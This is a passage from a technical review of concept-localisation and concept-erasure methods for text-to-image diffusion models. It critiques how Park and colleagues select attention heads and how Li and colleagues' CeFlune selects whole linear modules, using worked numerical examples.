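To test whether the time step matters, Park and colleagues computed a separate vector for each concept at each step, 1,700 in all. They plotted these with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat page so that similar ones lie close together. The vectors formed clearly separate groups by concept but not by step. They conclude that the time step does not significantly affect which heads are relevant to a concept.

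This is the most direct comparison of a selection across all denoising steps in any of these cases, but the plot makes the result look more precise than it is. It uses t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods but not distances, so the grouping alone shows only that a concept's vectors resemble one another more than they resemble those of other concepts. Suppose the vectors for animals at steps 1 and 50 had a cosine similarity of 0.6, while those for animals and colours had a similarity of 0.2. The plot could show the same neat groups if the 0.6 were 0.99. But at 0.6, a search at step 1 could rank the heads quite differently from a search at step 50. Park and colleagues also report cosine similarities, which suit this question better because they compare the vectors themselves.

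Some of the stability also comes from the method. Cross-attention keys don't change between steps, so colour will tend to rank first at every step in any head whose key for "white" happens to match most queries well. Averaging over 2,100 images adds stability too, just as averaging over prompts made the circuits of Méloux and colleagues more repeatable than the knowledge neurons for single questions.

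The result is also consistent with the earlier finding that some heads are most active early and others in the middle. For each head, Park and colleagues count which of 34 words scores highest, regardless of how much the head affects the picture. A head that has little effect at step 40 still adds a point to some concept. The pattern of relevance could therefore stay constant while the heads that most affect the picture change.

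### CeFlune and whole linear modules

The coarsest unit in these cases is an entire weight matrix. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), Li and colleagues propose CeFlune, a method that selects whole linear modules, which they call "Unit Neurons". A module that turns 1,280 numbers into 1,280 others contains about 1.6 million weights. Nearly every image generator has such modules, so Li and colleagues could apply CeFlune to five families of models with quite different designs. They discuss NeurErase, an earlier method that switches off neurons in cross-attention, as related work.

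The idea comes from brain scanning, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with their activity at rest. For CeFlune, the task is a prompt that names the concept, and rest is an empty prompt. The response of a module at one step is ψ(output) − ψ(input), where

ψ(h) = (share of entries of h that are not close to zero) · Σ|hᵢ| / ‖h‖

For h = (3, 4), every entry counts and the second factor is 7/5, so ψ is 1.4. For (5, 0), half the entries count and the second factor is 1, so ψ is 0.5. For (30, 40), ψ is 1.4 again. The measure therefore depends on how widely activity is spread over the entries, not on how strong it is. If naming a concept made a module's output ten times as large without changing its pattern, the response would stay the same.

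Li and colleagues record this response at every denoising step and average it over several random seeds. This gives each module one curve for the concept and one for the empty prompt. CeFlune selects the module if the two curves are not significantly correlated. Most other methods sum or average scores across steps, which discards their order. CeFlune uses the shape of the whole curve, so it can detect a module that responds at different steps when the prompt names the concept.

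However, correlation ignores any constant difference or positive scaling between two curves. Suppose a module's responses at three steps are 1, 2 and 3 with the empty prompt and 11, 12 and 13 with the concept. The concept raises the response by 10 at every step, but the correlation is perfect, so CeFlune would not select the module. Nor would it if the responses with the concept were 10, 20 and 30. CeFlune is therefore most likely to miss persistent responses, which Forget-It-All was designed to favour.

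CeFlune can also make the opposite error and select a module when the concept makes no real difference to it. For example, a module might respond with 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01 in one condition and 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.01 in the other. The two sets of responses have a correlation of zero, so CeFlune would select the module even though the fluctuations are tiny. Averaging over seeds reduces such noise but can't remove it completely.

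The lack of a significant correlation is also not evidence of a difference, and whether a correlation is significant depends on the number of steps. At the usual 5% level, a correlation of about 0.28 is significant with 50 independent points, but with 20 points it must reach about 0.44. A model that uses fewer steps could therefore end up with more selected modules because the test has less data.

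The prompt enters Stable Diffusion's image model through the cross-attention modules that compute keys and values. Their responses stay the same at every step, so both curves are flat and the correlation between them is undefined. Whether CeFlune selects these modules depends on how its test handles an undefined correlation.

The empty prompt is also a crude contrast here, as it was in CAD. Comparing "a parachute in a garden" with "a garden" would at least exclude modules that respond equally to every prompt.

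After the search, Li and colleagues retrain the selected modules to steer the model's predictions away from the concept and pull the modules' responses towards those for the empty prompt. They report that CeFlune erased six concepts, largely preserved the quality of other images, and on average resisted attempts to restore the concepts better than the methods they compared it with.

The erasure works well, but it is weak evidence that the concept was stored in the retrained modules. As with the facts that Hase and colleagues edited, a successful change doesn't show where the original information was, and a module with more than a million weights has ample capacity to learn something new. Retraining an equally large set of modules that CeFlune had rejected would test its selection more fairly, since any set of that size might be enough to erase a parachute.
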